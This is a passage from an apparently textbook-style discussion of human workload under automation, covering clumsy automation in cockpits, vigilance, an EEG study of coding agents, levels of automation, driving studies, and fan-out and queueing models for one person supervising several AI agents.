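More recent estimates are much larger, but they rest on weaker methods. METR collected 5,305 coding sessions from seven of its own technical staff and used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI. METR estimates that the staff finished the work with the agent about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as that engineer would have. The sessions include only work for which the staff chose to use the agent. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as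 fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR suspects that even the value figures are too high, because people are poor at estimating how they would have done without AI.

An agent can speed up work much more than it adds value, because it changes which jobs people do. METR's example is a researcher who gets an AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. If she would never have built it herself, she has added a small job to her day, along with the work of supervising it, rather than saved *H* minutes.

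### Clumsy automation

Even a correct count of minutes doesn't measure how intense the work is or when it happens. Automation can reduce total work time and still make the worst part of a job worse. *Automation Problems*, a set of lecture slides, defines *clumsy automation* as automation that helps where people don't need it but not where they do. The term comes from Earl Wiener, who studied how airline crews worked with computers.

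A flight crew enters its route into the flight computer in advance, and the aircraft then follows the route while the crew has little else to do. Shortly before landing, the air traffic controller assigns a different runway, and one pilot has to reprogram the computer while both should be looking out, talking to the controller and configuring the aircraft. To use invented numbers, the crew would have 30 minutes of work in the last hour of cruise without the computer, and 13 in the 15 minutes before landing. The computer removes 15 minutes of work from the cruise and adds 3 to the approach. Total work falls from 43 minutes to 31, but the crew now has 16 minutes of work to do in the last 15, so it has to rush something or leave it out.

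Crews of the Boeing 757, one of the first airliners with a computerised cockpit, told Wiener (1989) that they were enthusiastic about flying it but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener describes such cockpits as less physically demanding but requiring a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring, so counting only physical tasks would have made the job look lighter.

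Clumsy automation can also take away people's ways of coping with a heavy workload. Busy people normally postpone whatever can wait, but this is harder when a machine won't continue until they enter something. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* describes such changes in strategy as a danger, along with extra work at the busiest times, and applies the concern to operating rooms and nuclear plants as well as aircraft.

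The organisation may also use up the saving by cutting staff. The airline captain Dirk De Winter notes in *Workload management in a 2-man flight deck* that early passenger jets had crews of three to five, while modern ones have two. A few keystrokes have replaced the navigator's skills. The smaller crew works well while the flight goes to plan, but when something goes wrong there are fewer people to share the work. A software team that shrinks because agents write most of its code could face the same problem during a serious outage.

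### Why watching is tiring

Clumsy automation makes the quiet periods quieter still, but a person who seems to be resting during them may be working hard to keep watch. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviewed research on different kinds of watch-keeping tasks, people's workload ratings, brain measures and stress, and concluded that keeping watch takes hard mental work. People also became less engaged and more distressed, and these changes grew with the difficulty of the task. Psychologists had long considered watch-keeping undemanding, and thought people missed more signals as time went on because too little stimulation made them less alert.

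On this view, the watcher has to keep looking, judging and deciding that nothing is wrong, which uses up mental resources she has no chance to restore. Helton and Russell (2015) contrast this with the theory that monotony causes the decline, and stress that the resource theory concerns specific processes of mental control rather than a general store of willpower. The dispute matters to designers because more breaks and clearer signals should help a watcher who is worn out, but giving her something to do may help more if she is bored.

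Too little demand can also harm performance. In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that people's attentional capacity shrinks during undemanding tasks, leaving them less able to respond when demand suddenly rises. They tested this in a driving simulator. People drove by hand, with automated speed control, with automated steering, or with both, and compared rotated shapes on the screen whenever they had attention to spare. The number of correct answers per second spent looking at the shapes fell as automation took over more of the driving. A smaller capacity would explain the result, but drivers with little to do might instead have tried less hard.

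In a 1997 simulator study by Stanton, Young and a colleague, cruise control that kept a distance from the car in front reduced drivers' load. When the system did not respond to that car, four of the 12 drivers failed to take over in time and crashed into it. The sample is small, but the result shows why a designer should not count every drop in load as a benefit. In a tally of work removed and created, five minutes of monitoring counts the same whether it comes in one long quiet watch or in short looks at something that is changing, although the person may be in a very different state afterwards.

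### An EEG study of coding agents

Schutz and colleagues' study, published in late 2026, measured load during the new kinds of work. They studied *vibe coding*, in which a developer describes what she wants and lets AI write the code, often without reading it. Enthusiasts believe this lightens the work and leaves developers just as committed to their own projects.

Eleven students each did two 20-minute sessions wearing an EEG headset. In one session they used GitHub Copilot Chat, which answered questions and proposed changes that they applied themselves, and in the other they used Cursor's agent, which edited the files directly. Five students used the agent on a project of their own and Copilot Chat on a web application they had never seen, and the other six did the reverse.

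To measure load, the researchers divided theta power at the front of the head by alpha power further back, and compared this ratio with the student's resting value. A load of 0 means no change from rest. The scale is logarithmic, so a load of 0.25 means the ratio was about 1.3 times its resting value, and 0.94 means about 2.6 times. The median loads, and the number of people each is based on, were as follows.

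| Code | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own project | 0.67 (6 people) | 0.94 (3 people) |
| Unfamiliar code | 0.25 (5 people) | 0.49 (6 people) |

Cognitive load was higher with the agent than with the chat assistant on both kinds of code. The gap was largest while students wrote prompts (0.81 against 0.39) and looked at the running program (0.74 against 0.45). It was much smaller while they read the AI's output or the code, so the extra load came mostly from saying what they wanted and checking whether they had got it. On their own projects, 79 per cent of students' prompts to the agent included constraints or other specifications, compared with 39 per cent of their prompts to the chat assistant.

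The students also read the code less often with the agent than with the chat assistant. On unfamiliar code, they read it in 34 per cent of the rounds between prompts with the agent and 62 per cent with the chat assistant. On their own code, the figures were 29 and 73 per cent. They looked at the running program more often with the agent, in 83 per cent of rounds compared with 47 per cent. Running a program shows whether a button works, but it may not show that the code behind it is insecure or hard to change.

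To estimate motivation, the researchers compared alpha power on the left and right sides of the forehead. A positive value suggests a tendency to approach an activity, and a negative value suggests a tendency to withdraw. Students' median was 0.38 when they used the chat assistant on their own projects. With the agent, it was close to neutral, at −0.04 on their own projects and 0.17 on unfamiliar code, and strong values in either direction were rare. Schutz and colleagues call this *interest atrophy* and suggest that people find an outcome less rewarding when they did not make the choices that led to it. Students who used the agent on unfamiliar code also reported more trust in AI than those who used it on their own projects, but performed no better. The "vibe paradox" in the title refers to the finding that delegation left people less interested and more trusting without lowering their load.

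The evidence for the shift in checking is fairly strong, because a statistical test comparing each student's two sessions supported it. The load figures are much less certain. Schutz and colleagues reported them without a statistical test, and the highest one comes from only three people because two recordings failed. Each row of the table also compares different students. The six who used the agent on unfamiliar code had a lower median load in that session (0.49) than in their session with the chat assistant on their own project (0.67), but both the tool and the code changed, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of either. The two tools also had different editors and default models.

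The motivation finding has the same weaknesses and also depends on an indirect measure. A reading near zero is consistent with indifference, but it could also come from someone working calmly. The headset's dry electrodes give a noisier signal than laboratory equipment, and the front pair sat next to the positions researchers normally use. Above all, nobody in the study worked without AI, so the results can't show whether an agent adds to the load of programming by hand.

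### When people report less effort

Other studies, however, suggest that agents reduce cognitive load. In *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025), developers reported that vibe coding reduced their cognitive effort. Students in Chen and colleagues' study agreed that they experienced less load with the agent than with Copilot (an average of 3.95 on a five-point scale where 3 was neutral). They solved 60 per cent of their tasks correctly with the agent and 25 per cent with Copilot. Correct solutions took up 12.5 minutes of their time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot.

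Those times overstate the saving somewhat. The researchers counted every minute with Copilot but left out the time the agent spent working, even if the student sat and watched. In total, the job took slightly longer with the agent. The load ratings are also judgements made after the work, and the SAP developers in Brandebusemeyer and colleagues' study rated AI more favourably in general than when they rated one task at a time.

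Still, the two student studies may disagree more because of how their tasks were set up than because of the difference between ratings and EEG. Chen and colleagues gave their students written tasks, which the students typically copied straight into the prompt, so stating the goal took almost no effort. When using Copilot, many then spent a long time installing the software needed to run the code, whereas the agent did this for them. Schutz and colleagues got each student's own project running before the session, and for the unfamiliar application they supplied screenshots instead of written requirements. Their students had to put the goal into words themselves, and the agent had less tedious work to do for them.

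In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a group of robots, either by remote control or through a helper that herded the group with ready-made movements. Average load on a 21-point version of NASA-TLX was clearly lower with the helper (9.66) than without it (11.87). People still had to watch the group's shape and decide when to change commands, but they could state the goal with a simple command and see at once whether the robots were going the right way. Few coding jobs are so easy to specify and check. A developer is more likely to get similar relief from an agent if she starts with a clear written request and tests she trusts than if she has to work out what she wants as she goes along.

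## Choosing which functions to automate

Once a designer knows where a person's load comes from, she has to decide how much of the work to automate. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) notes that automation is a common remedy when a complex system demands more than its operators can manage. It gives the example of a nuclear power plant, where operators watch many gauges and an alarm sounds automatically when certain events occur. The alarm takes over some of the monitoring but leaves the decisions to the operators. A system that also chose the response would relieve them of more work, but it would also change their job.

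### Four stages, each with its own level

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a scheme that many researchers still use to describe choices about which functions to automate. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have a lower or higher level of automation, depending on how much of the work the machine does.

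The level of automation at one stage does not determine the level at another. A hospital could have a machine diagnose patients and a doctor choose the treatment, or the reverse.

Suppose an analyst on a company's security team receives several hundred alerts a day, most of them harmless. For each one, she must collect the relevant records, work out whether someone is attacking the network, choose a response, and carry it out, perhaps by disconnecting a laptop. An agent could help at any of these stages.

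| Stage | Agent at a lower level | Agent at a higher level | Work left to the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collects the records for each alert | Also hides alerts that look harmless | Interpret the records, decide and act; sometimes check the hidden alerts |
| Analysing | Groups alerts that may be related | Concludes that an attack is under way and explains it | Judge whether the explanation fits the records, then decide and act |
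| Deciding | Lists possible responses | Chooses one response | Judge whether the choice is right and what else it would disrupt |
| Acting | Disconnects a laptop on her command | Carries out a response with many steps and reports back | Confirm that it worked and undo any mistakes |

If the agent only gathers records, the analyst does less searching but still has to think about every alert. If it also explains the alerts, she has to judge conclusions she didn't reach herself. To check them properly, she has to go back to the records, which uses up some of the time the agent saved her.

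When the agent also chooses the response, she can approve it without forming her own view of the attack. This works until the agent chooses badly or stops working, and then she has to start from the beginning. Automating only the last stage carries much less of this risk because she still makes the decision. But it doesn't save her much thinking, since the work it removes is mostly typing.

Mistakes are also easier to notice at some stages than at others. If an agent wrongly disconnects a laptop, the owner soon complains, but if it discards an alert about a real attack, the analyst has nothing to look at.

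### What 18 experiments found

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined what people gain and lose as the degree of automation rises. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on tasks such as controlling an industrial process or air traffic.

The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, with manual work at 0. A condition ranked higher if the machine did more within a stage, went on to a later stage, or both. This rule cannot rank a machine that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a later stage, but none of the experiments compared two such machines.

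They then ranked the results, counting two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose people perform better with the highest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, which tie. The three conditions form three pairs. In two of them the more automated condition gives the better result, and the third is a tie, so

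τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82.

The 3 is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and the 2 under the root is the number of pairs that differ in results. Averaging τ over the experiments gave the following figures.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
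| Performance on a secondary task while it works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Load as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked but made things worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls.

The evidence that automation reduces load is weaker than the evidence that it improves performance. Load ratings fell with more automation in six of the 12 experiments, showed no relationship in four, and rose strongly in two. The average effect narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Performance on secondary tasks improved in only three of eight experiments. Situation awareness declined in five experiments, improved in two, and did not change in four.

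The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. The τ for performance was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, and they recommend keeping people at least partly involved in deciding and acting if they may have to take over. This is plausible and fits what happens to the analyst who only approves responses. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is uncertain.

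Ranking also discards a lot of information. A large benefit counts the same as a small one if both are statistically significant, and a small experiment is more likely to produce ties. A designer can therefore use the figures to judge the direction of an effect, but not to estimate how many seconds an extra step of automation would save operators or how many they would lose in an emergency.

Later work on simulated air traffic control is consistent with this. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave people either a lower or a higher degree of help in detecting conflicts, where aircraft are on course to come too close together. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people with the lower degree of help resolved it faster than those with the higher degree.

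A designer could offer the two kinds of help together. According to *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), this could be beneficial if the simpler aid keeps working when the more ambitious one fails, and harmful if both fail. For the security analyst, a list of supporting records beside each recommended response would be a good safeguard only if the agent's mistakes in choosing a response don't also affect the list.

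### Do the results apply to skilled work?

Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students doing tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that the results therefore tell designers little about skilled people in complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the experiments used anyone other than students:

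- air traffic controllers, for whom the degree of automation made no difference to any outcome
- airline pilots, who performed better with more automation
- military personnel who were not experts in the task, and who performed worse with more automation
- military personnel with some relevant expertise, for whom it made no difference to performance or situation awareness.

In their own experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning had licensed nuclear power plant operators work in a full simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation had no effect on the operators' performance or load, but it improved their situation awareness, the opposite of the overall pattern in the meta-analysis.

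This is a strong reason not to use the averages to predict how experts will perform, but it gives less reason to stop worrying about breakdowns. Of the five experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers measured how well people took over after a breakdown, so there is almost no evidence on whether the lumberjack effect applies to experts.

The two researchers also doubt that levels of automation describe real equipment well. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had first given pilots a strict hierarchy of levels to follow. Some dropped it after trying it, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, nobody said yes.

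Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to David Kaber, who had run several of the 18 experiments and defended the approach. By their account, he accepts that individual experiments conflict and that models based on how people process information may not describe operators in complex systems. But he considers the levels useful and the best tool researchers can offer designers, and wants to make them more detailed. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that adding detail won't help if the concepts are wrong.

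Kaber also points to driving, where the engineering society SAE has adopted levels of automation as a standard. Jamieson and Skraaning object that the standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in driving.

Endsley, who worked with Kaber on three of the experiments, had given designers a more specific recommendation. She and a colleague concluded from a 1995 experiment that intermediate levels of automation were best for keeping people aware of the situation and able to take over. Onnasch and colleagues found little support for a safe intermediate level. In their results, each step up in automation tended to make things somewhat worse when the automation failed.

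The scheme is still useful as a checklist because it requires a designer to specify what her agent does at each stage and draws attention to the point where a person stops choosing. It is much less reliable for predicting cognitive load, and it leaves some important decisions open. When designing for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to it. They found nothing useful on either question in the research on levels of automation.

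### The evidence from driving

Driving is a better test of whether automation lightens the load, because researchers have studied it many times at several degrees of automation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of two kinds of system. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car in front while the driver steers. Highly automated driving, in the review's sense, controls both speed and steering, ideally so that the driver no longer has to watch the road all the time.

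Across 32 studies, drivers rated their load, on a scale from 0 to 100, at an average of 43.5 when driving manually, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 with highly automated driving. In 12 studies, drivers also did tasks on a display in the car. They completed 12 per cent more tasks with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and more than two and a half times as many with highly automated driving.

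The large drop in the ratings depends heavily on one research team's studies. Fifteen of the studies compared highly automated driving directly with manual driving. In six of them, all by Young and Stanton, load fell by about 46 points on average, but in the other nine it fell by only about 10. All six used the shape-comparison task from Young and Stanton's work on underload, so drivers still had a task to do when the car took over the driving.

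Vasta and Biondi (2025) reached a different result in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. They analysed 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, of systems that control speed and steering while the driver keeps watching and stays ready to take over. In the table, a positive number means that load was higher when driving manually, and a negative one that it was higher with automation. The numbers are in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

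| Measure of load | Average effect | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' ratings | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Bodily signals | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Behaviour, mostly reaction times | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| All measures | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |

Overall, partial automation made no detectable difference to load. The ratings pointed to slightly lower load and the reaction times to slightly higher load, but the reaction times are hard to interpret because people can respond slowly when they are either too busy or drowsy. In one of the studies that de Winter and colleagues reviewed, drivers reacted to a lamp in 1.73 seconds with automation and 1.06 seconds without it, and many complained of drowsiness.

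The results differ partly because the drivers had different duties. Being allowed to look away relieves a driver of a task, but having to supervise the system replaces one task with another. The measures also differed. The average of 22.7 comes from ratings alone, and ratings were also the measure most favourable to automation in Vasta and Biondi's analysis.

Automation seems to relieve people mainly when they have other work competing for their attention. In studies where drivers had a second task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding (an effect of 0.58). In studies without a second task, the effect was only 0.06. This fits the large drops that Young and Stanton found. The comparison rests on only five studies with a second task, so it needs a direct test.

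The difference between simulators and real roads is a less likely explanation. Nearly all the studies in the 2014 review used simulators, but when Vasta and Biondi compared the two settings, they found no significant difference in the effect on load. They also found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if they showed clear effects. This could have made the effects on load look larger than they are, which is another reason to treat dramatic results with caution.

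Even where load stayed the same, drivers behaved differently. With partial automation they looked away from the road more, by about half a standard deviation. In simulators they were also much more likely to do something unrelated to driving, although studies on real roads found no clear difference. Automation lets drivers look around more, which can help them spot more along the route, but they may use that freedom for something that doesn't make them safer. In a military study that de Winter and colleagues describe, drivers who had to look for objects along the route found 47 per cent of them in an automated convoy and 39 per cent when driving manually. In a simulator study, drivers with a visual task inside the car noticed 63 per cent of sudden roadside events with automation and 77 per cent without it.

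### Differences between people

Averages can hide different effects on different people. In one of the on-road studies that Vasta and Biondi discuss, drivers who were used to partial automation reported a lower load with it, while newcomers reported no difference. A designer who tests a system on newcomers might therefore underestimate how much it will eventually reduce load and miss the risk that experienced users become complacent.

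Ability may matter as well as experience. In *One size fits one*, Greenwell Barnden (2019) noted that earlier studies found inconsistent links between people's cognitive abilities and how much they benefited from automation, and suggested this was because the automation didn't help with the ability being measured. In the simulated air traffic control task designed to examine this, people accept aircraft into their sector, hand them on to the next, look for conflicts and answer questions about flight levels. Greenwell Barnden predicted that the benefit of automating part of such work would depend on how well a person can multitask.

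*How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examined this question for automation that sometimes makes mistakes, again in simulated air traffic control. Imperfect automation is the harder case because a poor multitasker may benefit most from giving up a task but also have the most trouble checking the automation while doing the others. If so, the same agent could reduce one person's workload and increase another's, depending on how often it is wrong.

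### Why "automate whatever you can" fails

Engineers can learn what a machine can do by testing it, but not what kind of job it leaves for the person. Bainbridge made this point about process plants, where operators were given the tasks left over after automation. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested whether it is better to automate all or only part of a task when the person has other tasks to do at the same time.

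Twelve pilots did three tasks at once in a flight simulator. They kept the aircraft on a set path, watched a panel of lights and gauges for anything abnormal, and dealt with targets on the ground. Only the automation of the targeting task changed between trials. In manual trials, the pilots found each target, identified it, chose the weapon and fired. With partial automation, the computer did everything except fire; the pilot confirmed the target and weapon, then fired. With full automation, the computer also fired, but pilots still had to watch it because they knew they would have to report how many targets it had destroyed correctly.

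The pilots flew most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation and least accurately when they did all the targeting by hand. But they noticed problems on the instrument panel faster with partial automation, which left them the last step of the targeting, than with full automation (3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81). A designer has to decide how much extra error in the flight path to accept so that pilots notice problems about half a second sooner. The answer depends on where the aircraft is flying and what might go wrong.

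The pilots' ratings of their load didn't differ between any of the conditions, including fully manual work. Hancock had expected full automation to feel more demanding because pilots would be responsible for shots they didn't control. The automated trials lasted six minutes and the manual ones four, which may have hidden a difference. The experiment was also small, the pilots performed almost perfectly on the panel and the targets, and six minutes is too short for boredom to set in. The results show that fully automating a task can have mixed effects on a person's other work, but not that partial automation is generally better.

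More generally, a person who is responsible for a task still has work to do after a machine takes it over. Hancock cites earlier experiments in which a fully automated task became an additional monitoring task, and warns that automating at every opportunity can harm the system as a whole. Each piece of automation may look sensible by itself, but together they can leave a person with five machines to watch. He also describes other ways to divide a task, such as having a computer hold an aircraft's height while the pilot steers it left and right, or having the two take turns, although taking turns adds the work of handing over.

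### Questions for the designer

The order of these questions matters because a designer who first asks what an agent can do is likely to find a use for every capability. The example uses the security analyst and invented numbers.

1. *At which stage does the person have too much to do?* If the analyst spends most of her day collecting records, an agent that gathers them attacks the problem directly. One that disconnects laptops for her would be more impressive but save her little.

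2. *What can she stop doing altogether?* If she has to check every response herself, the agent has replaced choosing with checking, and the designer should compare the time and load of the two. The relief is much more certain if the organisation accepts the agent's decisions on some kinds of alert and checks only a sample. Someone other than the analyst then has to accept responsibility for the ones she never sees.

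3. *Does she need to be able to take over?* If so, she should go on choosing some of the responses herself, even if the agent could choose them all. The evidence for this from skilled work is thin, but the precaution is cheap compared with finding out during an attack that nobody in the team knows what to do.

4. *How often will the agent be wrong, and what will a mistake cost?* Suppose letting it disconnect laptops by itself saves a minute per alert, and a wrong disconnection costs the company 90 minutes of people's time. The saving disappears if the agent is wrong more than once in 90 alerts. A missed attack would cost far more, so a designer should work out the limit separately for each kind of mistake. The cost of a mistake may also rise as people lose practice in dealing with one.

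5. *Which actions should stay with a person even if the sums favour the agent?* People who do the work can often see limits that a designer can't. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, restricted their automation to supporting functions and held workshops with expert controllers to find out how far they would accept delegation and when control should pass from one to the other. The analyst might let an agent disconnect an office laptop at once but insist on deciding about a server that runs a hospital ward.

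6. *What happens to the rest of her work?* A trial should include her other tasks, people of different ability and experience, and at least one failure of the agent. If it helps with the alerts but she becomes slower to notice a call from a colleague who has found a real attack, the designer should try giving the agent less to do before adding another agent to watch the phone.

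## Setting how many agents one person supervises

Once one agent works well, an organisation usually wants the same person to supervise several. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which one person controlled anywhere from one to 12 unmanned aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles. That range is too wide for a general number to be much use, but a designer can estimate the number for her own system from a few timings.

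### Fan-out

*Neglect time* is how long an agent can work acceptably without human attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person must attend to an agent before she can leave it alone again. Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes and then needs the developer for 4. Each cycle lasts 24 minutes and takes 4 minutes of her time, so she has time for 24 / 4 = 6 such agents. This number is the *fan-out*. With *NT* for neglect time and *IT* for interaction time, it is

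*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1.

The 1 in the formula is the agent she is attending to while the others run. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed the formula for ground robots, but it works for anything that alternates between running alone and needing help.

Either doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes or halving the interaction time to 2 minutes would raise the fan-out to 11. A clearer report at the end of each job can therefore raise the fan-out as much as a more capable agent can, provided the developer still checks the work as well as before.

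The formula assumes that the agents are alike and that their tasks are independent. If the agents differ, she can add up the share of her time each one takes. An agent with the timings above takes a sixth of her time, and one that runs for 6 minutes and then needs her for 6 takes half. Managing one of the demanding agents and three of the others would take all of her time.

### When agents have to wait

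The formula also assumes perfect timing, with each agent needing her just as she finishes with the last. In practice two agents often need her at once, so one has to queue. An agent can also wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the formula as a waiting time, *WT*:

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

If each agent spends 3 minutes in the queue and 3 minutes unnoticed, the fan-out is 20 / (4 + 3 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the original figure.

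When the developer turns to an agent, she also has to remember what it was doing and find out what has happened since. Cummings and Mitchell count this reorientation as part of interaction time. They couldn't measure it separately, because mouse clicks showed which aircraft a person was dealing with but not when she had understood its situation. A designer who times whole interactions has already included reorientation, so adding it separately would count it twice.

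Putting the waits in the denominator treats them as time the person has used up. This makes sense when she is idle because she has missed a problem. But when one agent waits because she is working on another, the formula has already counted that work as interaction time, so it is likely to give too low a number of agents. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

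They tried it on 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Three people used each of four versions of the system:

- a table of times and targets
- a timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule
- a timeline with aircraft that armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

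Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. In the harder session, including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the version. The drop was smallest in the version that fired automatically and needed people only for exceptions. People using that version had less to do but still had to notice when an aircraft needed a new plan.

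Unnoticed problems caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 for queues. They accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, counting the time people took to work out and send a solution as waiting. Warnings of busy periods were meant to prevent overload, but people who received them did surprisingly badly. They kept trying to fix the predicted bottlenecks, which took up attention they needed elsewhere, and they lost track of the aircraft.

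These percentages are rough because each version had three people. Cummings and Mitchell also recorded a problem as unnoticed when a person was doing nothing on screen, even if they were thinking about it. Everyone had four aircraft, so the experiment shows how much the waits change the prediction but can't test whether the prediction is right.

### Testing the predictions

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, varied the number of agents each person supervised. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze in eight minutes, and any robot still in the maze when time ran out was lost. The robots found their own way to a destination, but the person had to locate a city on a map before a robot could pick up an object. This map task stood in for work such as examining a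 camera image.

People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but eight brought no clear improvement. They also lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with smaller teams. The best size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. As the team grew, people became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

Neither formula reliably predicted how many robots one person could use well. The original formula gave a higher fan-out when the timings came from larger teams of robots, and it reached the right range only with timings from teams of six or eight. The formula with waits gave similar answers whatever the team size, but they were below the number of robots people could actually use well, even though Cummings and Mitchell had offered its result as an upper limit.

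The original formula failed because neglect time changed with the size of the team. People with two robots had spare time and kept redirecting any robot that seemed to behave oddly. With eight robots, people left each one alone for longer, partly because they sent robots deeper into the maze, while interaction time hardly changed. Neglect time therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the agent, and a developer who times herself with one agent may underestimate how many she could run.

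A developer can also overestimate neglect time. Crandall and Cummings stopped counting when the robot reached its destination or the person stepped in, both of which are easy to record. But a coding agent can go wrong in its second minute and keep working for another 18. Its neglect time is then 2 minutes, and the developer can only discover this by examining the work. The safest approach is to measure at several team sizes, including the one she plans to use, and to judge the finished work as well as the timings.

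### Why waits grow so quickly

*Utilisation* is the share of working time in which the person is busy with demands from the system. Suppose each agent sends a request every 24 minutes on average, and the developer takes 4 minutes on average to deal with it. Four agents give her 16 minutes of work in every 24, a utilisation of 67 per cent. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the simplest model in queueing theory gives an average wait of

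*W* = *T* × *U* / (1 − *U*),

where *T* is the time each request takes her and *U* is her utilisation. With four agents the wait is 4 × 0.667 / 0.333 = 8 minutes. With five, utilisation rises to 83 per cent and the wait to 20 minutes. With six, the fan-out from the first calculation, she has no spare time in which to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue grows without limit.

The rise is steep because her spare time, 1 − *U*, shrinks. Going from four agents to five increases her work by a quarter but halves her time for clearing a backlog. Each backlog then lasts longer, and more requests arrive before she clears it.

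This model overstates the wait for coding agents because it assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however long the queue is. An agent that has stopped to ask a question sends no more requests until the developer answers. The formula even gives a wait of 0.8 minutes for a single agent, which has no other agents to wait behind. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a model closer to her situation, in which paused agents' questions wait for a person who answers at most one at a time.

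Engineers use a standard correction for this when modeling machines that wait for a mechanic. It assumes that each agent runs for 20 minutes on average, waits, then takes 4 minutes of her time, with running and answering times varying at random as before. For the same example, it gives these results.

| Agents | Utilisation, simple queue | Average wait, simple queue | Utilisation, agents pause | Average wait, agents pause | Requests answered per hour, agents pause |
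|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4 min | 47% | 1.5 min | 7.1 |
| 4 | 67% | 8 min | 60% | 2.6 min | 9.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 20 min | 72% | 4.0 min | 10.7 |
| 6 | 100% | no limit | 81% | 5.7 min | 12.1 |
| 8 | over 100% | no limit | 93% | 10.4 min | 13.9 |

The waits are much shorter when agents pause, but extra agents achieve less because they spend more time idle. Adding a fourth agent lets the developer handle about two more requests an hour. Adding a seventh and eighth together lets her handle fewer than two more, and raises her utilisation from 81 to 93 per cent. An organisation that counts only output might still want all eight because output keeps rising slightly, even though she loses nearly all her slack.

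### Radio calls for air taxis

The simple queue is more realistic when agents can't stop and wait. An aircraft in flight soon reaches its next reporting point, whether or not the pilot has dealt with the last one. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler used this model to study how many air taxis one remote pilot could handle. They took their timings from an earlier simulator experiment in which 12 licensed pilots made radio calls to air traffic controllers for either four or 12 aircraft flying between San Jose and San Francisco. An exchange took about 14 seconds on average. Saephan and Sadler then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each fleet size from four to 12.

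| Aircraft | Utilisation | Average wait for a call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

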